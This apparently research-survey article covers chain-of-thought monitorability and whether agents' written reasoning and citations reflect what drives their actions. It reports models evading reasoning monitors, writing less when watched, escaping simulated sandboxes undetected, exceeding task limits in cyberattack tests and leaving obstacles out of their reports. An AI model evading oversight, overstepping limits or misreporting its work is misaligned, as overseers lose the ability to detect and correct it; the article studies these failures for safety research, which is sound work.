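where λ sets how much the reasoning counts. Developers may have good reasons to add S. They may want the reasoning to be shorter, to use valid steps or to contain nothing offensive. But if S penalises a thought such as "I will pay without approval", the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer making such payments or by no longer mentioning them. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two. The log would look better after training in both cases, and an auditor couldn't tell from the reasoning alone which had happened.

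Some of this pressure is indirect. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the model to give agreeable answers can also change its reasoning. People who see the reasoning when they rate answers may unintentionally reward the reasoning too. Over several rounds, even using a monitor to find and repair faulty training tasks may favour models whose faults don't show in their reasoning.

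Leaving the reasoning unsupervised is also risky, because nothing requires the text to remain readable English if developers greatly increase training that rewards only results. R1-Zero's mixed-language reasoning shows how readability can begin to decline, but correcting this, as DeepSeek did for R1, means training the reasoning text directly. Korbak and colleagues don't want to rule out such supervision altogether, since it might make models reason more safely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also acknowledges in an issue brief that supervising the reasoning could turn out to be the right choice even if it makes models harder to monitor.

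More computation per token weakens the necessity argument. A model with more layers can take more steps before it has to write, and running the same layers repeatedly has a similar effect. A 100-layer network that runs its layers four times per token can take 400 successive steps before writing its first word. Tasks that once required written reasoning may then no longer need it.

Mint's *Caution*, an opinion piece, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses a method of this type, called recurrent depth, though this is unconfirmed. According to Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat*, OpenAI disputes the press account behind such claims. The company acknowledges that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but says it did not intend this.

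Other architectures could remove the need for text. A model that reasons in a continuous latent space feeds the output of its last layer back into its first layer as lists of numbers instead of words. It could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing any of it down. A developer could store the numbers, but a reviewer would need a method for interpreting them.

OpenAI has examined some of these causes in its own models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) used two indirect measures: how well a model performs without written reasoning, and how far it can control what it writes. Models that predicted text better after their initial training also reasoned better without writing, as did models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase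 a model's control over its reasoning. Research in March 2026 found that models mostly could not shape their reasoning on request, as The Decoder reported in *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, but newer models do this considerably better.

Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. They call both measures imperfect. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor. An increase in either measure is therefore a warning, but developers still need to test whether monitors catch fewer violations.

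Cost also discourages readable reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, finds that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. Developers can often get similar performance and better monitorability by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, but they have to pay for more computation. A company that processes thousands of refunds a day would have a reason to choose the shorter reasoning.

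### OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its system card, which describes the model's safety tests, reported a "substantial" decline in the monitorability of its reasoning compared with earlier models. In one evaluation, Infobae reports, Astra wrote less when told that someone was monitoring its chain of thought.

According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, some of Astra's successful simulated attacks consisted only of tool calls, with no reasoning, even at the highest reasoning settings. Either these attacks did not need long reasoning, or the model could carry what it needed through the calls and their results. In both cases, an investigator would have to rely on the event log because the reasoning field would be empty. This makes it less likely that harmful actions by a capable agent will generally come with a written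 plan.

Another of OpenAI's findings fits the necessity argument better. Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that Astra could not yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems. OpenAI added that the model was getting better at obscuring them.

Astra's reasoning could also still be informative. AISI tested whether the model would go beyond its assignment in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Astra completed an attack on outside targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial Express reports that Astra often recognised the limits of the task in its reasoning before it exceeded them. A log of the tool calls would have shown the attack, but the reasoning helped the testers tell whether the model had overlooked a limit or had noted it and gone ahead. A developer could also act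 on this diagnosis, since the behaviour became much less common when the testers stated explicitly that anything not listed was off limits.

OpenAI reports that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in several broader tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. This is encouraging, but the drop could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitor detected less of its misbehaviour. Because Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor, OpenAI needs evidence that the monitor would still have detected such behaviour if it had occurred.

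The decline continued in November 2026, when OpenAI reported in a system card that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests. Citing this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that such monitoring will soon have little value where it is most needed. He accepts, though, that monitors which read both reasoning and actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage. OpenAI also reported in the system card that the new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. The refund agent could likewise leave out the missing approval, so a company should be careful about relying on the agent's closing report.

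### AISI's measurements across models

AISI had warned of this development in May 2026. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations, reviewed the literature and did their own analysis. They examined how oversight is used to audit a model before release, monitor it during use and investigate incidents afterwards. They concluded that the foundations of all three uses were likely to erode without intervention.

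AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its pre-release tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published on 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

| What AISI measured | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
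| Hardest maths problems solved without written steps, by the time a strong competition student would need | About 6 minutes at most | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave a simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2); 32% (a model code-named DERWENT) |

The maths result bears most directly on the necessity argument. Every model AISI had previously tested needed written steps to solve problems that would take a person an estimated 6 to 40 minutes, but GPT-6 Astra can solve some of them without any. These times don't translate directly to other work. A refund decision that takes an employee 40 minutes might consist mostly of finding documents, which an agent would still do through tool calls that a developer can log. Still, models are clearly becoming able to solve harder problems without written steps, and the change is large for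 a single generation.

AISI asked the models to try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor read only the agents' actions, not their reasoning. The figures come from the weakest of the simulated sandboxes and from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. They also exclude runs in which the model refused, which were 64 per cent of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations.

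A developer who loses confidence in the reasoning might plan to rely on the record of actions instead. But AISI's figures suggest that monitors are also having more trouble with the actions of recent models, at least when the action needed is simple. The test did not measure how readable the models' reasoning is. To find out how much a monitor gains from also reading the reasoning, one would have to compare results with and without it on the same runs.

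AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently when someone is monitoring them, which would make tests of monitorability a less reliable guide to normal use. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI says monitorability remains a goal. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before release, is developing better ways to measure it and studies what affects it. OpenAI now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools. Pachocki and colleagues describe monitorability as a central part of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or release. OpenAI is also investigating monitors that read a model's internal activations,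 the numbers it computes while generating text, and says it combines several safeguards so that it does not depend on any one.

OpenAI published the decline in Astra's monitorability and released the model with additional monitoring. This partly follows the advice of Korbak and colleagues, who asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They suggested, for example, that a developer might go back to an earlier version if monitorability fell during training. They would not necessarily object to Astra's release, since they wanted developers to weigh monitorability against other evidence of safety. But the release shows that a developer whose goals include monitorability may still accept a decline in it.

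The company that runs the refund agent cannot influence this decision. When it moves to a newer model, its software may keep filling the same reasoning field, but with shorter or less informative text. The company can check for this before switching by giving both models the same test claims, some with an approval for the wrong item, and having reviewers look for the wrongful payments in each set of logs. If reviewers find fewer with the new model, the company should add other checks, such as software that compares the approved item with the item on the claim before releasing the money.

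## Do an agent's actions follow the reasoning it writes?

Correcting a refund agent's thoughts will prevent wrongful payments only if the thoughts influence the payments. That link can fail at two points. The agent's stated decision may not follow from its reasoning, as when it notes that the manager approved only a hotel but concludes that it should pay for the ticket. Or its action may not follow from its stated decision, as when it concludes that it should refuse the claim but then calls the payment tool. A reviewer can find the first failure by reading the thought, and the second by comparing the thought with the event log.

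Even when reasoning, decision and action all agree, it takes an intervention test to show whether the text influenced the action.

### Stated decisions and actions in poker

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, examined both connections in simulated games of Texas Hold'em between agents. Poker suits this purpose because a program can calculate a reasonable reference action for every decision. The program estimates the player's equity, roughly the chance of winning the hand, from 500 random simulations. It compares this with the pot odds:

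pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

A player who has to pay 10 chips to stay in for a pot of 50 has pot odds of 10/60, or 0.167, and breaks even by winning one hand in six. The reference rule is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, call if it is slightly above them, and raise if it exceeds them by at least 0.05.

Wang first compared the agents' decisions with their actions by having a program search their prose for phrases such as "should raise" and take the last one as the decision. The decision found this way contradicted the action in 26.4 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the agents instead stated their decision on a separate labelled line, the rates were 0.7 and 1.8 per cent, and 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Most of the apparent contradictions had arisen because the prose often mentioned several options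 and the program picked the wrong one. A company that uses keywords to compare an agent's thoughts with its payments would risk many such false alarms, which it can avoid by having the agent record its decision in a separate field.

The low rates are less reassuring about the reasoning itself, because the decision line comes just before the action in the same reply and the model has to do little more than repeat one word.

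Wang found more problems in the step from reasoning to decision. In a separate run of 150 hands, Haiku had to write down its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. It departed from the reference action in 731 of 1,928 usable decisions, and Wang could sort 653 of these errors by cause. The last column of the table below applies these categories to the refund agent.

| Cause of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) | Equivalent in a refund claim |
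|---|---|---|---|
| Bad input (equity estimate off by more than 0.15) | 37.8% | 51.5% | The agent misreads what the manager approved |
| Misapplied rule (decision contradicts the agent's own figures and rule) | 33.4% | 8.4% | The agent notes that approval is missing, then decides to pay |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% | The policy can be read either way |

In one logged hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It restated the rule from its prompt, which was to raise if equity exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05. The rule therefore required a raise at any equity above 0.217, but Haiku called. It wrote that calling was profitable and that the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents" did not justify raising.

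Calling had a positive expected value. With 10 chips to call and 50 in the pot, an equity of 0.42 gives an expected gain of 0.42 × 60 − 10 = 15.2 chips. But the decision contradicted the rule Haiku had just written down. The explanation also appears after the decision in the log, so it can't have been an input to the decision, although it may still describe what led to it. A developer who checked only whether the agent carried out its stated decision would find nothing wrong with this hand.

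Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5 per cent were more cautious than its rule required. Wang attributes this to hedging, in which qualitative doubts override the arithmetic. The percentage alone is weak evidence for that, since any departure is cautious when the rule requires "raise". A further experiment supports the explanation better, because misapplications fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions when Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats.

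Wang argues that these results don't depend on the reference policy being correct. That is true of the comparison between Haiku's stated rule and its decision, but the reference policy determined which decisions counted as errors, and the simulations determined which equity estimates counted as bad.

### The file-lock task

In the poker study, Wang compared what the agents wrote with what they did. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) also removed and replaced their agent's reasoning. The agent manages three log files and a report through a command line. It must archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked one, and leave the report locked at the end.

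The first message lists the state of every lock. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches the lock on a randomly chosen file. The agent learns which file changed but not its new state. If beta.log started unlocked and its lock has switched once, the agent has to work out that the file is now locked. The messages and executed commands stay in the context, so the agent always has the information it needs.

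Mouseli and Moayedi tested two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can answer with or without written reasoning. They measured

violation rate = attempts to move or delete a locked file / all such attempts on files awaiting archiving

They also varied how much of the agent's earlier text remained in the context, much as some providers delete reasoning from earlier turns.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
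|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Reasoning before each command, only the commands kept | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning before each command, the visible replies kept | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Reasoning before each command, reasoning and replies kept | 1.4% | 3.4% |

Writing reasoning before a command reduced violations far more than keeping the reasoning from earlier turns did. The agents didn't reduce violations by doing less. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B completed about three quarters of its tasks without a violation, compared with 44 per cent without reasoning.

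Earlier reasoning mattered more in longer runs. With sixteen turns and seven switches, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 4.6 per cent of attempts when it kept only its commands and in 1.7 per cent when it also kept its reasoning. In a short run, the thought just before the faulty action is the best place for a developer to start investigating, but in a long run earlier thoughts may also have contributed.

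### Notes that go out of date

An earlier thought can also mislead an agent. Mouseli and Moayedi selected moments at which the agent had correctly noted whether a file was locked. They then continued each run twice, once with an announcement that the lock had switched and once without. For each model, the switch locked the file in half of the 150 cases and unlocked it in the other half.

After a switch made its "unlocked" note out of date, Qwen3-8B without fresh reasoning still moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases. When the researchers removed its notes, it did so in only 10 cases. The outdated note therefore caused errors even though the announcement contradicting it was in the context.

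To measure how well the agent responded, Mouseli and Moayedi calculated an update sensitivity. It is positive when the agent moves a file less often after it is locked and more often after it is unlocked. When Qwen3-8B reasoned afresh, it moved the file in 52 of 75 cases without the locking switch and 21 with it. It moved the file in none of the 75 cases without the unlocking switch and 19 with it. The sensitivity is the average of the two changes:

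½ · [(52 − 21)/75 + (19 − 0)/75] ≈ 0.33

Without fresh reasoning, it was only 0.07. Reasoning at the moment of action therefore made the agent more responsive to the change.

In all 21 remaining cases in which Qwen3-8B moved a newly locked file, its reasoning concluded that the file was unlocked. The action matched the reasoning, but the reasoning was wrong. In 11 of these cases, the agent reached that conclusion even though it wrote that the file's lock had switched "again". Labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence of events reduced the unsafe moves from 26 to 13 in a repeat of the experiment. A developer could fix the refund agent in a similar way by adding a time and sequence number to each change in an approval.

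### Filler text and accurate facts

Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether the benefit came from the content of the reasoning or only from the extra text. They took 400 saved prompts for each model and placed different texts before the next command. The table gives the violation rate per attempt, which is higher than in the full runs because these prompts come from later turns and the models chose their commands under different settings.

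| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| As many dots as the reasoning had tokens | 46.6% | 39.6% |
| Reasoning from a different run | 82.1% | 40.0% |
| Accurate table of every file's lock and location | 31.7% | 15.6% |
| The model's own reasoning for this prompt | 5.8% | 4.3% |

The dots made almost no difference. Reasoning from a different run did not help either, although it was fluent and on the right subject. It appears to have made Qwen3-8B much worse, but the rate is based on only 28 attempts, and the number of violations was almost the same as without reasoning.

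The most surprising result came from the accurate table, which showed the agent the correct state of every lock immediately before the command. The agent still often moved files listed as locked. With the table, Qwen3-8B also checked files less often and moved them more often, so the total number of violations did not fall. The model's own reasoning therefore both recovered the facts and connected them to what the agent was allowed to do. Similarly, a clearer database entry might not stop the refund agent from making a wrongful payment if the agent doesn't connect the entry to the rule.

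### Reasoning from another history

When a thought matches an action, either the thought led to the action or the model had already selected the action and wrote the thought to fit it.

*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the thoughts in example runs for training a research agent. For each step, Claude received the action the agent had already taken and explained why it was reasonable. A model trained on such examples can learn to write thoughts that fit its actions without learning to choose its actions by reasoning.

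A swap test can distinguish between the two explanations by pairing a history with reasoning that supports a different action. Mouseli and Moayedi made two copies of a prompt that differed only in whether one log file was locked. They had the model write reasoning for each copy, then swapped the reasoning and recorded the next command. If the history had already determined the action, the swap should make little difference. The table shows how often the agent moved the file.

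| History and reasoning | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| File locked, reasoning for locked file | 0 | 0 |
| File locked, reasoning for unlocked file | 43 | 41 |
| File unlocked, reasoning for locked file | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| File unlocked, reasoning for unlocked file | 45 | 41 |

For Qwen3-8B with the locked file, changing the reasoning raised the share of moves from 0 to 43/114 (about 38 percentage points). Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed the share by at most 2/114 (less than 2 points). The agent broke the rule because it acted on reasoning it had written for another history, even though its context contained the correct state of the lock.

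This is much stronger evidence than a match between text and action. The test is also more natural than inserting a mistake, because the model itself wrote the replacement text for an almost identical situation.

When the agent had to work out the current lock from a later switch, the result held for Qwen3-8B but was weaker for Qwen3.5-9B. With exchanged reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved a locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 with its own reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 12 of 303 pairs, compared with 7 with its own. Reasoning had reduced the number of pairs in which Qwen3.5-9B moved a locked file from 98 to 7, but had not made it more likely to move unlocked files. An exchange therefore had little effect, because the model's reasoning produced little difference between how it treated locked and unlocked files.

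Changing one fact in the reasoning also had much less effect than swapping all of it. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the explicit statements about the lock, the decision to move the file changed in one pair. In one edited text, Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still had "don't touch" beside it, and the agent left the file alone. The action seems to depend more on the conclusion and plan than on the individual facts. A developer who corrects "the ticket is covered" but leaves "I will now pay" in the context may see no change in the action, and could wrongly conclude that the reasoning had no influence.

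The study is a preprint that tested two small models from one developer on a task with four files. The swaps show that the written reasoning can determine an action. They don't show that it includes everything that shaped the action, and the hint tests suggest that it may not. Reasoning can also cause an action and still be wrong, as it was when the agent relied on a false conclusion in the exchanged text.

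### How early the choice settles

An agent's written reasoning may influence its action well before the text states a decision. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, in a text-based grid where it had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction immediately.

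The model gave the direction it eventually took an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the final quarter. Its preferred direction changed six times on average before settling, so it had usually not made a firm choice at the start. But the preference settled at a median of 49 per cent of the way through the text. In decisions where the reasoning stated a commitment, the preference nearly always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

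A sentence such as "I will go left" may report a choice the model has already made, though earlier text could still have influenced that choice. When Okcu and colleagues gave the agent partial reasoning taken from other decisions, its forced choices followed that reasoning. Directly changing the model's internal activations gave only limited control. For an auditor, this means that the last sentence before a payment may not contain the reason for it, and that text written after the choice was settled is not necessarily false.

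Agents can also learn to resist bad reasoning. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) presents a method for training a model to judge actions. The researchers gave the model pairs of actions from the household game ALFWorld and inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse one. The model followed the wrong argument in 81.75 per cent of cases before training and 28.25 per cent afterwards.

The trained model still used its own reasoning to some extent, since its accuracy fell from 86.50 to 80.75 per cent when it had to choose without any. Resistance to false arguments is desirable for a company, but it also means that a developer who tries to steer the agent by editing its thoughts may fail, even if the agent normally benefits from reasoning. How closely an agent's actions follow its written reasoning is therefore not a measure of how good the agent is.

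### Tool calls and taps on a screen

The poker agents had four actions to choose from. In other tasks, an agent has to decide whether to use a tool, what to send it, or where to tap on a screen, so there are more ways for an action to depart from the reasoning.

Some departures occur before the agent writes anything. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, can detect that a task needs a tool even when the agent fails to call one. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compares when four models needed a tool with when they called one, and finds mismatches of up to 54.0 per cent. Most arose between the internal signal that a tool was needed and the call.

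Written reasoning may help close this gap. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) takes the share of cases in which a model judges correctly but acts wrongly, and subtracts the share in which it judges wrongly but acts correctly. On tasks that always required a tool, the difference was 42.58 percentage points for the standard version of qwen3-235b and 1.96 for the reasoning version. The two versions also differ in their training, so written reasoning may not account for the whole improvement.

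More reasoning doesn't reliably lead to better actions. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) made customer-service agents write a thought before every step. This helped in a few settings, but GPT-4.1's score on retail tasks fell from 63.48 to 52.46 per cent. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which an agent's reasoning led to a mistake. In one, the agent got a calculation wrong in its reasoning and never ran the code tool, which it used correctly when it didn't reason first. In another, it decided that a document was inaccessible and gave up without searching. A log that left out the reasoning would show only that the agent made no call.

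The written reasoning can also determine the action only partly. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers kept an agent's reasoning fixed and generated the next tool call 16 times, and the calls did not all have the same purpose. If the refund agent behaved this way, a developer who reran it from the same thought could see it pay the refund one time and check the approval again the next, so a single rerun would be poor evidence of what the thought had caused.

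Agents that operate phones sometimes contradict their own reasoning. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) examines a sample of these contradictions. In 61.1 per cent of them, the agent performed a different type of action from the one its reasoning called for. In 37.0 per cent, it chose the wrong target, which the researchers link to difficulty locating the right item on the screen. These are shares of the contradictions, not of all actions, so they can't be compared with the poker agents' error rates.

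### Tracing an action to its sources

Swap tests require control over the reasoning text, which customers of commercial models don't have. Attribution methods instead search the recorded trajectory for the parts that support an action.

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, point out that one action can have several sources. For the 140-euro refund, an auditor might ask where the amount came from or which rule the agent applied. The amount came from the claim form, and the rule is the clause on ticket prices. A method that returns only the most important step can't answer both questions.

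The method takes the auditor's question as input. It uses a small open-weight model as a proxy, so it needs no access to the model that acted. For the question about the amount, it would work roughly as follows.

1. It describes an alternative action that leaves out the detail in question, such as making a refund without committing to 140 euros.
2. It asks the proxy to choose between the real action and the alternative, and calculates how strongly the proxy prefers the real one. It does this twice with the labels exchanged and averages the results as J.
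3. It measures how sensitive J is to each token i in the earlier record. If e(i) is the list of numbers that represents the token in the proxy, this sensitivity is s(i) = ‖∂J/∂e(i)‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient.
4. It gives more weight to tokens related to the question. With R(i) as a measure of similarity to the question and τ as a setting for its influence, the weight is w(i) = s(i) · exp(R(i)/τ).
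5. It combines the weights within each step of the record and ranks the steps.

The full system combines the rankings from three proxies and returns a source with the later steps that connect it to the action. In the faulty refund example, an ideal answer to the question about the rule would list the policy clause, then the thought that the ticket is covered, then the payment.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on their own benchmark of 1,396 questions about recorded agent runs. The questions cover the policy behind an action, the origin of its details, the spread of failures and the source of unsafe behaviour. The system named the correct source for 64.5 per cent of the 1,041 questions held back for testing, compared with 60.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the commercial models they prompted directly. An auditor would still have to check every result, but a ranked list could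 save time when searching a long log.

The researchers say they trace the visible history, not causes inside the model that acted. Their results show the difference, since some proxies ranked the sources better than the acting model did, even though they agreed less with its choices of action. The method can establish that the claim form contains the amount the agent paid, but not that the clause or the thought determined the decision to pay.

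For that kind of question, someone has to intervene. *ReplayRCA* (2026) sets out a protocol for simulated environments in which every recorded action can be reproduced exactly. It restores the run to a chosen step, replaces the action there and lets the agent continue. As a control, it also repeats the original action from the same point, because the agent might succeed on a second attempt by chance:

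effect of the replacement = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

A developer could test a payment this way in a copy of the refund system. The result would show whether a different action would have made the run succeed, but not whether the agent's written thought caused the original action. To test that, the developer would have to replace the written thought and let the agent choose its action.

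### Checking beliefs before an action

If a mistaken thought can lead to a mistaken action, the agent might check its thoughts before acting. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this called SAVER. A language model writes four candidate lines of reasoning from different perspectives, and the system selects two that differ in structure. It then audits them for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, contradictions and conclusions without evidence. For each fault, it specifies what would count as a repair, changes only the affected part and audits the text again, for up to ten rounds. The agent acts on the text it finally selects.

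For the refund agent, such an audit should flag "the ticket is covered" because the database entry mentions only a hotel. The audit checks whether the available evidence supports the reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues call faithfulness. Even well-supported reasoning may not be what produced the action.

The researchers tested SAVER on question answering and fact checking, not on actions such as payments. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, SAVER reduced the average number of faults from 1.98 with ordinary chain-of-thought to 0.37, and raised the share of correct answers from 38.3 to 43.7 per cent. Without the repair step, the average was 1.56 faults and 44.0 per cent of answers were correct, so the repairs made the reasoning look much better without making the answers more accurate.

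The same auditing procedure guided the repairs and counted the remaining faults, so the number of faults may have fallen partly because the repairs tailored the text to that procedure. A company using such a system for refunds would need to test whether the repairs also reduce wrongful payments. It should also log the reasoning from before and after each repair, because the corrected version alone would not show an auditor the agent's original mistakes.

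## Do retrieval logs and citations show what an answer rests on?

To compare the refund agent's reasoning with its evidence, a reviewer must know what evidence the agent had. The search software can log which documents it retrieved for the agent without relying on anything the model writes, but the log can't show whether the model used a passage.

How much a retrieval log records depends on the developer. TruLens' *Semantic Conventions*, the documentation of a tracing tool, shows a record with the query and the retrieved text, more than the identifiers and scores in the OpenTelemetry format. Greptime notes that OpenTelemetry added a retrieval span only in version 1.40 of its conventions, so in older logs a search may look like any other tool call.

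Even the full search results may differ from what the model read, because software can reorder or shorten them before adding them to the context. An auditor therefore needs a list of the documents the search returned and a list of the passages that entered the context. Each entry should have a version number or a hash (a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does), so the auditor can tell, for example, whether the agent read last year's travel policy or the current one.

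### Not found, ignored or misread

If the refund agent had to search for the clause on ticket prices, three different faults could have led to the wrongful payment.

| Fault | What the log shows | What happens if the developer deletes the exception for approved prices and reruns the agent | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not found | The clause is missing from the context | Nothing changes, since the agent never saw the clause | Improve the index, the query or the ranking |
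| Ignored | The clause is in the context | The agent still pays | Add a check in software before the payment |
| Misread | The clause is in the context | The agent refuses, because it had relied on the exception | Reword the clause or the instructions |

The retrieval log alone identifies the first fault, and often its cause. If the clause is missing from the ranked list, the developer should examine the index and the query. If it is on the list but too low to enter the context, the ranking needs work. The other two faults look identical in the log. An incorrect paraphrase of the clause in a thought suggests that the model misread it, but the rerun is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the thought being faithful.

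*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares agents on 366 questions where some retrieved the evidence needed for the answer and others did not. Those that retrieved it answered correctly 73.8 per cent of the time, and the others 2.2 per cent. For questions like these, a developer should look at the search first. But agents with the right evidence still failed about a quarter of the time, and a retrieval log can't explain those failures. Agents that answered correctly also made 14 fewer searches on average than those that didn't, so more searching was not a sign of a better answer.

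### Correct citations and faithful citations

Suppose an employee asks the agent for the limit on train tickets, and it answers "120 euros [2]", where passage 2 is the clause on ticket prices. A reader may take this citation to mean that the passage was available to the model, that it supports the answer and that it caused the answer. The log can show that the passage was available, and a person can check whether it supports the answer by reading it. It is harder to establish that the passage caused the answer. If the company had trained the model on old policy documents, the model might have produced the figure from memory and then attached a passage that agreed with it.

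For an employee who only wants to know the limit, it is enough that the cited clause supports the answer. But if the company lowers the limit to 100 euros, it matters whether the agent bases its answer on the clause. An agent that does will give the new figure, while one that relies on memory may still answer 120 euros and cite the new clause.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. When a model answers from memory and then looks for a source that fits, they call it post-rationalisation.

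Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained to answer with citations. After the model had answered a question from five passages, they added a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different document and asked again. The model cited the altered document for that phrase in 12 per cent of cases when the document was random, 57 per cent when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 per cent when the model had already cited it for something else.

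Raw rates like these can mislead, because a model might have cited the document without the added phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a control that left the phrase out. For documents already cited elsewhere in the answer, counting any citation of the document gave a rate of 79 to 90 per cent with the phrase and 100 per cent without it. The control rate was 100 per cent because the researchers had selected documents that the model cited.

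For retrieved but uncited documents, the control rate is zero by construction, so any citation of the altered document results from the added words. This happened for 14.0 per cent of claims on Natural Questions, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent on two other datasets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9 per cent on a dataset of web text. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still in the context.

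Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web text. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search.

These tests show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but they don't establish where the answer came from. In the Joker example, the model may still have taken the name from the article. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model that cites the altered passage may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since that passage now contains the words.

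Evidence from inside a model suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short questions with a relevant or an irrelevant document, and copied internal activations from one run to the other. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the most decisive factors. Amplifying the components involved in citing by 20 per cent made more than 90 per cent of missing citations appear and had almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. The analysis covers one small model and simple factual questions.

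### Replacing a fact in the passages

Researchers can test where an answer came from by changing the fact in the documents. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) selected answers containing a number, usually a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They replaced that number throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. The model has used the passages if it gives the false number, and its memory if it repeats the original.

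Across six open-weight models, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the claims that could be classified came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2 per cent for the smallest model to 13.3 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model. Models that normally cited passages for their answers also did so when the answer came from memory. Asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, one model dated the film to 1977 and cited three passages, although those passages had been changed to give the year as 1952.

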